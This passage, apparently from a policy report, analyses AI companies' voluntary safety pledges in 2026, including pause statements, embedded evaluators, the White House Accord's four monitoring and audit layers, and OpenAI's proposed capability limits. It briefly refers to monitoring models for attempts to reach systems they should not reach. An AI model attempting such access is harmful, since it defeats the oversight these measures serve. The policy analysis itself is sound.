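At the World Economic Forum at the start of the year, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they favoured a pause if every competitor joined. Fudenberg and Koh infer that the companies would like to slow down together, but not alone.

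The two executives' statements can't show whether their companies are in a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a developer in either game could truthfully say it would rather everyone be careful than everyone rush. The executives also set no date, named no test of whether everyone had paused, and committed neither company to anything.

According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists later signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support international work on ways to control how fast frontier AI advances. They were therefore asking for help with the problem Amodei had raised in January, that an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

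In September, Amodei published an essay arguing for slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He also committed Anthropic, without waiting for its competitors, to host independent evaluators inside the company, as the previous section describes. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, soon voiced support for pacing. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

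Altman's promise to match Anthropic's offer to host evaluators is the clearest case of one company publicly promising to match another's safety measure. Anthropic's decision to go first seems to have been useful because it gave Altman a definite offer to respond to. However, the companies matched a form of access, not an amount of safety effort. Hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and both companies could claim to have kept their word while giving evaluators very different powers.

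Some critics object to the idea of restraint by agreement. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also cautioned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A joint slowdown resembles a cartel in that each member gives something up on the understanding that the others will too. Outsiders therefore need to know whether the companies are using the extra time for safety work.

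### The White House Accord

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of protection:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and attempts to get into systems they should not reach.
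2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor tests both the controls and the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord is not a conditional commitment, because no company's duties depend on whether the others carry out theirs. None of its four layers includes a report to competitors, and a company that suspected a rival of ignoring the Accord would have no agreed way to find out and no agreed response. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". A committee of each company's own board has the power to demand changes.

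A joint signing can still help companies that were willing to adopt these controls but worried about what they would lose by doing so alone. The controls don't limit speed, though, so in Gan's model the Accord leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

The companies later agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met with government officials on December 3.

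| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these deadlines had passed when the companies met, so it was too early to say whether they would comply. But the dates make the Accord easier to check than OpenAI's compute pledge, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor and who the auditor is. Judging whether the auditor is independent and thorough would take much more information.

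OpenAI was already asking for a stronger agreement. According to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed an agreed capability limit. OpenAI argued that shared rules would let companies keep developing without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. It published the proposal a few hours after Amodei presented his own ideas for legislation on the pace of development.

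The proposal would turn a company's if-then pledge into a rule for everyone, but it leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore make its models more capable without approaching the limit. The scores OpenAI has published for its own models come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

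### Do pledges change what companies do?

One reading of this record is that pledges do little to constrain companies without enforcement. Companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them. OpenAI's safety team reportedly never got the compute it was promised, and the company paid no formal penalty. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause when competition meant it had more to lose by keeping it.

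*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives this reading some support. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023, using a detailed rubric for each commitment and giving credit for publicly disclosed conduct. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

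These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a company keeps its other promises, since OpenAI came first in the study while facing doubts about its compute pledge. None of the eight commitments depended on what rivals did, so the study can't show whether making a commitment conditional on rivals' actions makes companies more or less likely to comply.

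The other reading is that public pledges change conduct even if companies don't fully keep them. OpenAI applied stricter rules to Astra because of a threshold it had published in advance. Its compute pledge gave senators a specific figure to ask about, and Leike's complaint about compute carried more weight because the company had promised his team so much of it. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators led its main competitor to make a matching promise.

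A pledge may also have unintended legal consequences. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. If a company has misled consumers about its safety work, a voluntary promise could become evidence against it. That would give companies a reason to keep their pledges, but also to word new ones more vaguely.

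A few cases can't settle which reading is right. Companies may promise mainly what they already intended to do. Several of them also slowed down or tightened their rules in the same few months of 2026, after the same incidents and under the same political pressure. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. The delay might have been a response to OpenAI's pause, a result of Anthropic's own policy, or neither. To tell these apart, an observer would need to know when each company learned of the other's decision and what it would have done otherwise.
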